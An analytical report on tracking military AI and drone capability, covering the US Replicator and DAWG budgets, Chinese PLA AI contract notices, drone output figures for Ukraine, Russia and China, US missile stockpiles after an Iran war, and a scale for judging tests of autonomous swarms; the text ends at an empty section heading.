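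Money can disappear or arrive late at every stage. If Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which largely limits spending to the previous year's amounts and programmes. Hicks and Sherman, two former Pentagon officials, calculate in *Move Fast and Scale* that the department spent nearly five years in total under such resolutions between 2011 and 2023. Contracting also takes time. Almost a year after Congress passed a large one-off package in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

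An analyst can estimate the result by multiplying the shares that survive:

value fielded = request × share appropriated × share contracted × share delivered × share fielded.

If 80 percent survives each of the four steps, a request for $1 billion yields 0.8<sup>4</sup> × $1 billion, or about $410 million of usable equipment. The four shares should all refer to the same date, since equipment missing this year may arrive next year.

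### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

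| Stage | What happened to Replicator |
|---|---|
| Request | About $1 billion over two years, in roughly equal halves |
| Appropriation | "More than" $200 million in March 2024, six months late; a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025 |
| Contract | Awards to more than 30 companies by November 2024; thousands of systems on order by June 2025 |
| Delivery | First systems about nine months after the announcement; hundreds by June 2025 |
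| Fielding | Apparently hundreds by the August 2025 deadline |

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number fielded is classified. But even 900 systems would have been less than half of 2,000, the lowest reasonable reading of "multiple thousands". Thousands more were already on order, so much of the shortfall at the deadline consisted of systems awaiting delivery, although late funding had probably delayed some of the orders. Hicks and Sherman think the programme may have reached its goal since then, but this is weak evidence because they helped to create it and have had no inside information since January 2025.

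The published sums are also unreliable. Congress spread Replicator's funding across several budget lines and agreed with the Pentagon to acknowledge only an approximate total, smaller than the real one, to hide which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying. An outsider who searched the budget for "Replicator" would have undercounted the spending. The Congressional Research Service lists the $200 million in addition to a $300 million request to move money from other programmes. But according to Hicks and Sherman, Congress used the sources named in that request to fund Replicator in the 2024 budget, so adding the two figures may count some of the money twice.

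Replicator was only partly AI-native. The Switchblade 600, one of the few systems that the Pentagon has named, is an attack drone that an operator can guide by hand. The Pentagon also hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. Software that coordinates a mixed group of drones is a better example of an AI-native system, because the drones could not act as a group without it. Delivery of several thousand Switchblades would have been good evidence that the Pentagon had more drones, but weak evidence that its forces depended on AI.

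After the two years, the Pentagon moved Replicator's first phase to DAWG and its second, on defence against drones, to a new task force. In December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific called Replicator "very much alive" and said that his forces were exercising with it. An analyst who tracked only the programme's name might have recorded a cancellation, so a watch list should follow the equipment and the units that receive it.

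### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, which began in October. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received the year before. Some of the increase is probably bookkeeping, since the Pentagon says the request brings drone spending under coordinated oversight for the first time.

Only $1 billion of the money was in the ordinary annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The other $53.6 billion, 98 percent of the total, depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority and which would provide the money only once. The Pentagon also wanted $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", all of it from reconciliation.

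The full House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each supported the $1 billion in their bills. Those bills cover the annual budget, so they neither rejected nor provided the other $53.6 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel expenses until the Pentagon sent Congress reports required by earlier laws.

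In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services, according to its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*. If this is on top of the $1 billion, the total would be about $4 billion, or 7 percent of the request.

The prospects for the rest are poor. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the spending bills already doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might still be possible to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Negotiations over defence spending were still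 going on as of 23 November, according to *Appropriations Update* (2026) by the lobbying firm Brumidi Group.

If Congress adopted the Senate committee's figure of $4 billion and the Pentagon signed contracts for half of it within a year, those contracts would be worth about $2 billion, less than 4 percent of the $54.6 billion request. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the Pentagon usually commits annual funds faster than reconciliation money. Even so, an analyst in Beijing who counted the full request as new American capability in April would have been badly wrong. The request is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but the annual bills are a better guide to what they can buy. The Senate committee's $4 billion would still be about 18 times DAWG's previous budget.

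### What Chinese contract notices contain

China publishes no comparable breakdown of its defence budget, so outside researchers usually have to start with requests for bids and notices of contract awards. The largest public study of the awards is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

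The researchers searched for notices by keyword, then used language models to pick out those related to AI and extract the winners and prices. They checked a sample by hand. The resulting dataset contained 2,857 notices and 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 had won at least two contracts when subsidiaries' awards were credited to their parent organisations.

Only 2,090 of the notices listed a price. These totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If the remaining notices had the same average value, the total for all the notices would be about $730 million. These are small sums for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

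Among the 338 repeat winners, the leading suppliers depend on the measure:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned companies | Fewer than the companies above | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

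State-owned companies received most of the known contract money, although the other companies won more contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the top state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90. McFaul and colleagues see signs of a broader supplier base, which seems fair. But they classified companies by how the companies describe themselves, and some that appear private almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

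The PLA's AI contracts covered many different things. Harbin Engineering University won one to model how a swarm of underwater drones could reorganise its mission, which is probably AI-native work. Others were for speech translation, drone simulators and a $5.1 million system for combining large amounts of data. Like the Pentagon's labels, the study's definition includes both weapons that need AI and tools that could work without it. It covers anything that supports the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

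The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives 16. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues left out the first four months of each year because some notices from early 2023 were missing. In a comparison of full years, an analyst might have mistaken this gap for a surge in buying.

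The public notices omit classified purchases, which probably include many of the contracts that matter most to the military balance. According to the study, a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only or single-supplier contracts that the PLA does not publish. A successful swarm project might therefore disappear from the notices just as it moves from research to production.

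*China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET's follow-up study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for bids from the same two years. It finds that the PLA sought AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to support decisions and combine data from different sensors. Requests for bids come before contract awards, so they provide earlier evidence, but it is weaker because the PLA may request systems that nobody can build.

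### Why American and Chinese totals do not compare

The Chinese notices total about $268 million a year. Comparing this with the $54.6 billion request for DAWG suggests that the United States outspends China on military AI by about 200 to 1. Using the $1 billion in the House committee's bill instead reduces the ratio to less than 4 to 1, but neither ratio measures the military balance.

The American figures are a request and a proposed budget, and they include manually piloted drones and training for their crews. The Chinese figure covers signed contracts, mostly for small technical projects, and excludes secret contracts and those with no published price. Public American totals are also incomplete, since the Congressional Research Service's analysis excludes classified funding.

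McFaul and colleagues convert yuan to dollars at market exchange rates, but a dollar's worth of yuan usually buys more engineering work in China than a dollar buys in the United States. If a Chinese laboratory could do the same job for half the price, equal spending would buy China twice as much work.

It is safer to compare each country with its own past, using the same sources and definitions. When the two countries must be compared directly, it is usually best to count equipment at the same stage of procurement, such as self-guiding drones on order that can cross the Taiwan Strait.

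### Which contracts deserve the most weight

Production contracts deserve more weight than research contracts, because a buyer who orders thousands of a system has usually decided that it works. The Pentagon publishes separate spreadsheets for procurement and research and development, so an analyst can see when a system moves from one to the other. For Chinese contracts, an analyst has to judge from the text and the price. In January 2024, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won a $167,000 contract to develop a "human-machine integrated" decision system, an amount that might pay for a prototype but not for large-scale production.

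Repeat orders are stronger evidence than first orders, since the buyer has had a chance to try the product. For instance, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reports that Neros Technologies delivered 2,400 drones to the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program and then received an order for 2,000 more. CSET's 338 repeat winners are weaker evidence because a company can win two contracts for unrelated products.

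A multi-year commitment gives a manufacturer a reason to build a factory or train workers. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected when the Pentagon requested $43.4 billion in one-off money for multi-year munitions contracts, calling this "at best, a contradiction in terms". But the committee also warned against multi-year contracts for immature designs. That warning applies to many AI-native drones, which can become outdated within months. For these drones, a promise to buy a minimum number each year without specifying the design would be a better sign than a five-year order for one model.

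Spending on sustainment and ammunition may be the best evidence that a military expects to use its weapons, though it often gets less attention than the weapons themselves. An attack drone needs a warhead, batteries and a trained crew. An AI-native one also needs people to collect new data and update its software as the enemy changes camouflage or jamming. A budget line that buys 10,000 such drones but pays for no updates suggests that the force is meant for display, unless another line covers the updates.

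Suppose in 2027 a Chinese brigade near Taiwan pays $200,000 for a study of drone swarms. This should hardly change anyone's estimate, since armies commission many such studies. An order for 500 drones in 2028 would matter more. If the brigade then ordered 3,000 of an improved version in 2029, with two warheads for every launcher, spare processors and a three-year contract for software updates, an analyst would have good reason to think it was preparing to fight with them.

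## Measuring drone and munitions production

Drones on order add nothing to a brigade's strength until a factory delivers them. Production speed will matter more if AI lets cheap weapons replace scarce crews. Training a replacement pilot can take years, so the supply of trained people has usually limited how many aircraft a country could send to fight. If software does the flying, the main limit becomes how fast factories can build the aircraft.

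Suppose a country makes 500,000 small attack drones a month, or about 16,700 a day. If a crew can launch ten a day by hand, the country needs 1,670 crews on duty every day to launch them all, and building another factory wouldn't help without more crews. If software lets one crew launch a hundred a day, 167 crews are enough, and the country could double production and still have enough crews.

Drone production totals don't show how many of the drones can guide themselves, because they count every drone the same way. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, described a trial in Georgia to senators in March 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Companies had to hit targets ten kilometres away in a forest that made radio control difficult. Some flew their drones on fibre-optic cable, while others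 used software that recognised the target over the last 100 metres.

### What a production figure can mean

News reports use the word "production" for at least six different things:

- Capacity is what factories could make with enough money, workers and parts.
- A target is what a government or company aims to make.
- A pledge is what an ally has promised to supply or pay for.
- An order is what a buyer has signed a contract for.
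- Output is what factories have finished.
- Delivery is what military units have received.

Published figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 range from 5 million to 20 million, mostly because they don't all measure the same thing. TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* gives the highest figure, and Novelly's (2026) *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* gives the lowest. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports the government's plan, and Stone's (2026) *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* reports an American forecast.

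| Figure for 2026 | Who gave it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Mstislav Banik, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister | Capacity, if allies pay for it |
| 7 million | Serhiy Boev, another deputy defence minister | Target for all military drones |
| 6 to 7 million | Metz | Forecast output of small FPV drones |
| 5 to 6 million | TechRadar | Forecast output, including naval drones |
| 5 million | Johnny Stringer, a NATO deputy commander | Forecast output |

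Banik told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million drones in a year if allies committed enough resources. This was not a forecast, and reaching that number in 2026 would have required a fivefold increase on the previous year. The other figures range from 5 to 7 million. The mix of drone types explains little of that range, since by Metz's count 4.4 million of the 4.5 million drones Ukraine built in 2025 were small. Most of the range probably reflects real uncertainty.

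Euromaidan Press describes Ukraine's drone output as roughly doubling every year. It reports 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, so output grew 2.8-fold and then about 1.8-fold. A total of 5 to 7 million in 2026 would be 1.25 to 1.75 times the 2025 figure, which is still fast growth but slower than before.

Even the figures for past years are uncertain. Tollast reports that Ukraine aimed to procure 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, but treats this as an indicator rather than a firm number because the industry is so fragmented. More than 500 companies make drones in Ukraine, according to Just Security. Metz's count of what Ukraine built that year is almost identical to the target. Ukraine may have hit its target almost exactly, or people may have started repeating the target as if it were a count.

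Figures also change meaning when journalists repeat them. Metz told Reuters that Ukraine will produce six to seven million drones in 2026, and that his own program will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027. Komersant's *The Pentagon has acknowledged Ukraine’s lead* reported that Ukraine "will be capable of producing" up to 7 million, although Metz was forecasting production, not capacity. Defence Matters' *Pentagon Says US Drone Industry Remains Years Behind Ukraine* reported that the American program "had ordered" its drones by February, which makes a plan for February 2027 read as if it had been completed by February 2026. An analyst should therefore record the original verb beside each number in the watch list.

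High output doesn't guarantee that front-line units have enough drones. Euromaidan Press cites an October 2025 estimate that a single Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. Even a hundred brigades using 500 each would use only 50,000 a month, while output in 2025 averaged about 370,000 a month. Unless the output figure is too high, specialised drone units, training, faulty drones and stocks must account for much of the difference.

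### Estimates of Russian output

TechRadar reports a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Russia probably makes between 1.2 and 1.8 million drones a year. In April 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. His figure is in the middle of the Ukrainian range but doesn't confirm the estimate, because he was describing past deliveries rather than the yearly rate of production.

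Both governments also had reasons to distort the numbers they gave. Putin was speaking to a home audience, and Ukraine was telling allies that it had overtaken Russia in drone technology. The Ukrainian estimate fits poorly with Euromaidan Press's view that Russia has been ahead in scaling up production for much of the war. Neither number merits a rating above C3 on the Admiralty scale.

Wreckage offers an independent check. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks, and came much closer to the truth than conventional intelligence had. If a factory numbers its drones in order from 1, then

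total made ≈ highest number found + (highest number found ÷ how many numbers found) − 1.

If the highest serial number among 20 wrecked drones is 9,500, the factory has made an estimated 9,500 + 9,500/20 − 1 = 9,974 drones. This method fails if the factory skips or scrambles serial numbers, which it can easily do.

### American orders and Ukrainian output

The US Drone Dominance Program will have ordered 200,000 drones by February 2027, which Ukraine makes in about 12 days at a rate of 500,000 a month. This comparison favors the United States because it compares American orders with finished Ukrainian drones. The program planned to order its first 30,000 drones in March 2026 and receive them over five months, but component shortages slowed the winning companies' deliveries.

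The program's targets later rise to 340,000 drones by the end of 2027, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes four buying rounds in which the number of suppliers falls from 12 to five, the quantity per round rises from 30,000 to 150,000, and the price per drone falls from $5,000 to $2,300. The Pentagon had previously paid $30,000 to $40,000 for a small drone, according to one of Metz's colleagues. The price may be a better sign of progress than the total, since a supplier can fill one large order at a loss but cannot keep doing so.

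Even 340,000 drones might not create much of a stockpile. Metz told senators that American forces would need hundreds of thousands a year for training alone. He also thinks going from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding after that. If he is right, growth should speed up from 2027, and a straight-line projection from early deliveries would underestimate later production.

None of these drones would be much use over the Taiwan Strait. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the range of an FPV drone at roughly 20 miles (32 kilometres), and Metz conceded that many of the drones in his trials are unsuited to Pacific distances. For that theatre, an analyst should count weapons such as LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone with a range of about 500 miles, and the Barracuda-500M, a cheap cruise missile made by Anduril. For Taiwan, 1,000 Barracudas would matter more than 100,000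 FPV drones, and Anduril expects to start delivering a first batch of that size in 2027.

### China's latent capacity

China makes about 2 million finished drones a year, mostly simple civilian models, according to TechRadar. That is far fewer than Ukraine makes. But a count of finished drones leaves out parts, and Ukraine depends on parts from China.

Tollast estimates that China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for multirotor drones and their components. China dominates the production of the motors and the neodymium magnets in them. It also leads in sensors and the older kinds of chip that control flight, and makes drone batteries from the same cells used in electric cars. It controls exports of germanium, which thermal cameras need. Some substitutes from other countries cost up to ten times as much.

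A typical FPV drone has four motors, so Ukraine's 6 million drones need 24 million. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian companies make 14 percent of the motors for the country's FPV drones, which leaves about 20.6 million to come from abroad. If most of those are Chinese, China makes more motors for Ukraine's drones than for the 2 million drones it assembles itself, which need about 8 million.

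Chinese farm drones are another example of latent capacity, meaning civilian production that a state could turn to military use. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide, and Ukraine's heavy bomber drones are closely based on this type of machine.

A missing part can hold back a whole industry, since

maximum output = the smallest result of (supply of a part ÷ number of that part in each drone).

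With only its own motors (about 3.4 million a year, at four per drone), Ukraine could build about 840,000 drones a year instead of 6 million, though stocks and other foreign suppliers would reduce the shortfall. China has already used restrictions on parts to apply pressure. In December 2024 it withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio, and it has also restricted Ukraine's access to magnets while more drone parts flow to Russia.

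The United States would have similar trouble. At the March hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that only one American company, ePropelled in New Hampshire, makes drone motors, and Metz agreed that the company could not yet make them at scale. He later estimated that "the vast majority" of drones in an early purchase probably contained Chinese motors. New rules exclude Chinese motors from the program, which makes the supply chain safer but could delay the drones.

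### Whether parts give earlier warning

Manufacturers need motors before they can assemble drones, so parts production should rise before drone production does. Parts production is probably the better indicator for the United States and Taiwan, because neither has much of a parts industry and a new American motor factory would have few customers other than drone makers. If ePropelled or a rival began making 10 million motors a year, an analyst could expect up to 2.5 million more drones months before they appeared.

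The argument is much weaker for China, because the parts factories already exist. Tollast mentions a report that China has ordered a million multirotor drones for delivery by 2026. That order would need 4 million motors, about a fifth of what Ukraine would import in a year. China could obtain them by cutting exports, without building a factory or buying new machines. Civilian demand for magnets and batteries is also so large that a military order of this size might not show up in national totals.

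Chinese exports of small motors would therefore be more informative than Chinese production. If shipments to all foreign buyers fell by a third while the factories stayed busy, somebody inside China would be using the motors that were no longer exported. Beijing might only be limiting exports as leverage in trade talks, so the analyst should also look for orders of parts that civilians don't need, such as fuzes, small warheads and launch containers. Orders that matched the drop in motor exports would be strong evidence of a military build-up, and would come before the finished drones.

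### Rebuilding missile stocks

Missiles are easier to track than drones, at least for the United States, which has few manufacturers and publishes delivery schedules. The stocks themselves are secret. CSIS estimates them by adding up deliveries over a missile's 20-year shelf life, then subtracting 5 percent for training and testing and whatever the forces have reportedly fired in earlier wars. Once an analyst has an estimate, a simple formula shows how long a country needs to recover from a war:

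months to rebuild = (target stock − current stock) ÷ (monthly output − monthly use).

Output here means deliveries to the country's own forces. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a good test because American forces used large numbers of three important weapons in 39 days. These were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which ships and submarines fire at targets about 1,000 miles away, and Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles.

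CSIS estimated in July that the United States had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left, down from 452 before the war (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The midpoint, 256, is 196 below the prewar stock. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, puts production at 96 a year, or 8 a month. If American forces received all of them and fired none, restoring the prewar stock would take 196 ÷ 8 ≈ 25 months.

The table does the same for the Patriot and the Tomahawk. The Patriot's pre-war stock comes from *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), and its monthly figure assumes that allies receive half of production, as they do now. For the Tomahawk, Ynet reports 207 deliveries in 2026. Its stocks are rounded from CSIS's estimate that American forces fired over 1,000, about a third of the total.

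| Missile | Stock before the war | Stock left | Deliveries a month, recent rate | Months to rebuild | Months at planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3,000 | 2,000 | 17 | 58 | 12 |
| THAAD | 452 | 256 | 8 | 25 | 6 |
| Patriot | 2,330 | 793 | 27 | 57 | 9 |

The last column shows how an analyst who confuses planned capacity with current output would underestimate the time needed to rebuild stocks. Manufacturers plan to reach the capacity to make 1,000 Tomahawks, 400 THAAD interceptors and 2,000 Patriots a year. At those rates, the United States could rebuild all three stocks within a year if it sent none to allies. But the factories have not reached that capacity, and Lockheed Martin doesn't expect to reach it for the Patriot until 2030.

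The formula also assumes a steady rate, which is rarely true for long. Park works from delivery schedules and expects the Tomahawk stock to recover by late 2030, fairly close to the formula's result. For THAAD he gives the end of 2029, more than a year later than the formula's result. One reason may be that allies are also waiting for interceptors. Saudi Arabia, for example, ordered 360 in 2017 and has received only some of them.

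Continued use lengthens the recovery. If American forces fired 4 THAAD interceptors a month, rebuilding the stock would take 49 months instead of 25, and if they fired 8 a month, it would never recover. During the 39-day campaign, they fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, or at least 27 a day, and each day's use equaled about a month of American deliveries.

A revised estimate of a stockpile can be mistaken for a change in the stockpile itself. In April CSIS estimated that the United States had started the war with about 360 THAAD interceptors and fired 190 to 290, leaving 70 to 170. In July it estimated that 234 to 278 remained, although fighting had resumed in the meantime. The figure rose because CSIS had raised its estimate of the pre-war stock, probably after newer budget documents showed deliveries that the older ones had not. The estimated difference between the pre-war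 and current stocks changed much less, so it is the safer number to track.

Orders for such missiles give very early warning of a rise in output. CSIS puts the time from a budget proposal to the last delivery at about 52 months, so a rival can see an American build-up coming years ahead. It can also see the current gap, since most of the Patriots that would close it depend on money that Congress has yet to approve. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that a former head of the US Army expected the shortage of interceptors to last into 2030. Nobody can apply the formula to China using public figures, because China publishes neither its stocks nor its deliveries.

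### A shift without AI

The Iran war may have shifted the military balance over Taiwan more than any AI system did in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) says that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that a shortage of interceptors reportedly led Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. Japan may have to wait longer for the 400 Tomahawks it has ordered. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) quotes CSIS's November judgement that the United States had enough missiles to fight Iran again, but that a war against China was a matter of "great concern".

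The United States still has plenty of cheaper bombs that are as accurate and powerful as its long-range missiles. But their range is under 300 miles, so aircraft would have to fly close to Chinese air defences to use them. This would put the United States at a disadvantage in the kind of war Culver describes, in which the side that runs out of key munitions loses. Park suggests, however, that China's lack of recent combat experience may make it hesitate until the missile stocks recover.

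An analyst looking for an AI-driven shift should first record missile stocks. If China became bolder around Taiwan in 2027, a fall in American interceptor stocks would explain it at least as well as a Chinese AI breakthrough.

Cheap autonomous weapons might eventually ease the shortage, but only for some tasks. The US Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, at less than $10,000 each, to shoot down Iranian attack drones. They will save few Patriots, because American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones. CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD or the navy's Standard Missiles in defending against ballistic missiles.

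### Better measures than totals

AI may make each drone more effective before it increases the number produced. Tollast cites a typical success rate of about 30 percent for FPV sorties, and much less with poorly trained pilots. If Ukraine launched 500,000 drones a month at that rate, it would get 150,000 hits. Software that raised the rate to 60 percent would add as many hits as doubling production, but production figures would not change.

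Cost per hit captures part of this:

cost per hit = cost of one drone ÷ hit rate.

A $500 Ukrainian drone that hits 30 percent of the time costs about $1,670 per hit. A $5,000 American drone with the same hit rate costs about $16,700 per hit. If a guidance computer adds $500 to the cost of the Ukrainian drone and doubles its hit rate, the cost per hit stays at about $1,670, but the army needs half as many drones, launches and crews for each target. An analyst should record the hit rate as well as the cost, since an army short of crews would gain a great deal from a change that the cost per hit doesn't show.

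The share of drones with autonomous guidance is harder to obtain, because factories don't publish it. Contract specifications and processors found in wreckage give a rough idea, though only combat evidence can prove that the software works. Armies may also avoid jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cable. In some Russian units, 30 to 50 percent of FPV drones use it, compared with about 15 percent in Ukraine's forces, according to Euromaidan Press. A rise in this share would suggest that an army does not yet trust its drones to guide themselves.

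The time between design changes shows how quickly an industry learns. Shaheen told the March hearing that Ukrainians change their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon's program holds a competition every six months. Metz replied that the six months applied only to the physical drone, and that companies often retrain its software every night or every week. Because hardware and software change at different rates, an analyst should time them separately. Tollast cites one account that users modified the software of DJI drones 40 times in two years of war, or about once every 2.6 weeks. Chinese drone makers were already working to 90-day design cycles before Russia's full-scale invasion.

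Outside investigators can measure hardware changes by examining wreckage. They have found cameras made for FPV drones on the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, and they can date the first wreck that contains each new part. If a new antenna appears in week 1, a new camera in week 7 and a new processor in week 11, the average interval between changes is five weeks. The true interval may be shorter, because investigators can miss a version that Russia built in small numbers.

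Fast design changes also make a stockpile less useful. Metz expects American units to use up their small drones within months instead of storing them. If China stored a million drones of a single design near the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan then learned to jam that design, most of them would be of little use until Chinese technicians updated them. An analyst measuring a stockpile should therefore also find out how long it takes to update.

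## Judging tests, exercises and combat use

The value of a drone stockpile also depends on whether the drones work when an opponent is trying to stop them. Armies and manufacturers publish plenty of evidence about this, such as television footage and claims about battles, but usually leave out the numbers an analyst needs.

### A scale of evidence

An analyst can place reports about autonomous weapons on a scale of six steps, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

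| Step | What happens | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staged demonstration | The maker or the army chooses the targets, the weather and the footage | That the system cannot do the job even once |
| 2. Instrumented test | Testers record every attempt, hit and human intervention | That one lucky success followed many failures |
| 3. Exercise against a free-playing opponent | The other side chooses its own moves and may win | That the system works only if the enemy follows a script |
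| 4. Exercise under jamming | Another unit cuts radio links and disrupts satellite navigation | That the system needs a clear signal |
| 5. Repeated use by ordinary units | Regular crews operate it for months without the maker's engineers | That it works only for the people who built it |
| 6. Sustained combat use | An enemy faces it for months and tries to defeat it | That a real enemy can quickly make it useless |

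Weapons don't always go through tests, exercises and combat use in that order. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn quote a description of Ukrainian products going from prototype to the front within weeks, which leaves little time for formal tests. A weapon can therefore have a long combat record and no published hit rate. Analysts should record each stage separately and give more weight to the first evidence from a new stage than to another success at a stage the weapon has already reached.

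### Five questions about any test

- How many machines did each operator control?
- How often did people step in?
- Did anyone cut the links between the operator and the machines?
- Did the crew or the software know the targets in advance?
- How many attempts failed?

The number of drones one operator can look after depends on how often each drone needs help and how long that help takes. If each drone in a swarm needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes, one operator can look after at most 600 ÷ 30 = 20 drones. A swarm of 200 would then need at least ten operators, even if one person could launch it with a single command.

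The last question matters because a maker can film many attempts and release only one. If a weapon fails 80 percent of the time, ten attempts still have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

### What a clean record is worth

Even an honest record with no failures proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit on *p*, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

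(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the "rule of three". A 1995 medical paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, takes it from the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise judge an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages. Up to 15 percent of the pages could still contain one. Similarly, a drone that completes 20 flights without a failure could still have a long-run failure rate of 15 percent (13.9 percent by the exact formula). Jose (2023) calculates that it takes 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that a process is at least 95 percent reliable.

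The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples. After one success, 3/*n* gives an impossible 300 percent, while the exact formula gives 95 percent. If one of 20 flights fails, the upper limit rises to about 22 percent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they match the conditions of interest. Twenty flights on a calm day are weak evidence about flying in a storm. A single flight by 100 drones also doesn't count as 100 trials of the software that coordinates them, because one fault could bring down the whole swarm.

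### China's swarms

In March 2026 Chinese state television showed a test of Atlas, a drone swarm system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. According to The EurAsian Times (2026), the drones found and hit a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on a test range. The launch vehicle released one drone every three seconds. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports the company's claim that one person can control 96 drones, and its engineers' claim that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal".

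This is a staged demonstration, so it belongs on step 1. A system that picked one of the three vehicles at random would be right a third of the time, so one success would have a likelihood ratio of only 3, even if a working system were always right. Five correct choices in a row, with the vehicles rearranged each time, would have a ratio of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. The launch rate also matters. One vehicle would need 285 seconds to release 96 drones, so unless several vehicles launched at once, the first drone would have to wait nearly five minutes for the last or attack without it.

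The National University of Defense Technology ran a test with more than 200 drones. DroneXL (2026) reports that Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher there, said the drones had used an anti-jamming algorithm in tests with electromagnetic interference and could plan their own paths when jammed. That would be close to step 4 if an independent unit had done the jamming, but so far the only evidence is the developers' word. DroneXL relied on an Indian broadcaster, which relied on a Hong Kong newspaper, which relied on Chinese state television, so all four count as one source.

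Both Chinese claims far exceed fifty drones per crew, the number in the illustrative threshold for cheap autonomous mass. But the threshold also requires another unit to jam the drones during an exercise, so an analyst should not yet mark it as crossed.

A less spectacular report may be more informative. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes footage from 4 January in which a Chinese naval unit playing the enemy sent waves of attack drones at very low altitude, while another force tried to stop them with shipborne missiles and other defences. The footage doesn't establish whether the attackers could choose their own tactics, as step 3 requires, and it is better evidence about ship defence than about autonomy. But Morris and colleagues stress that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, and regular training is how a force gets to step 5.

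### American collaborative aircraft

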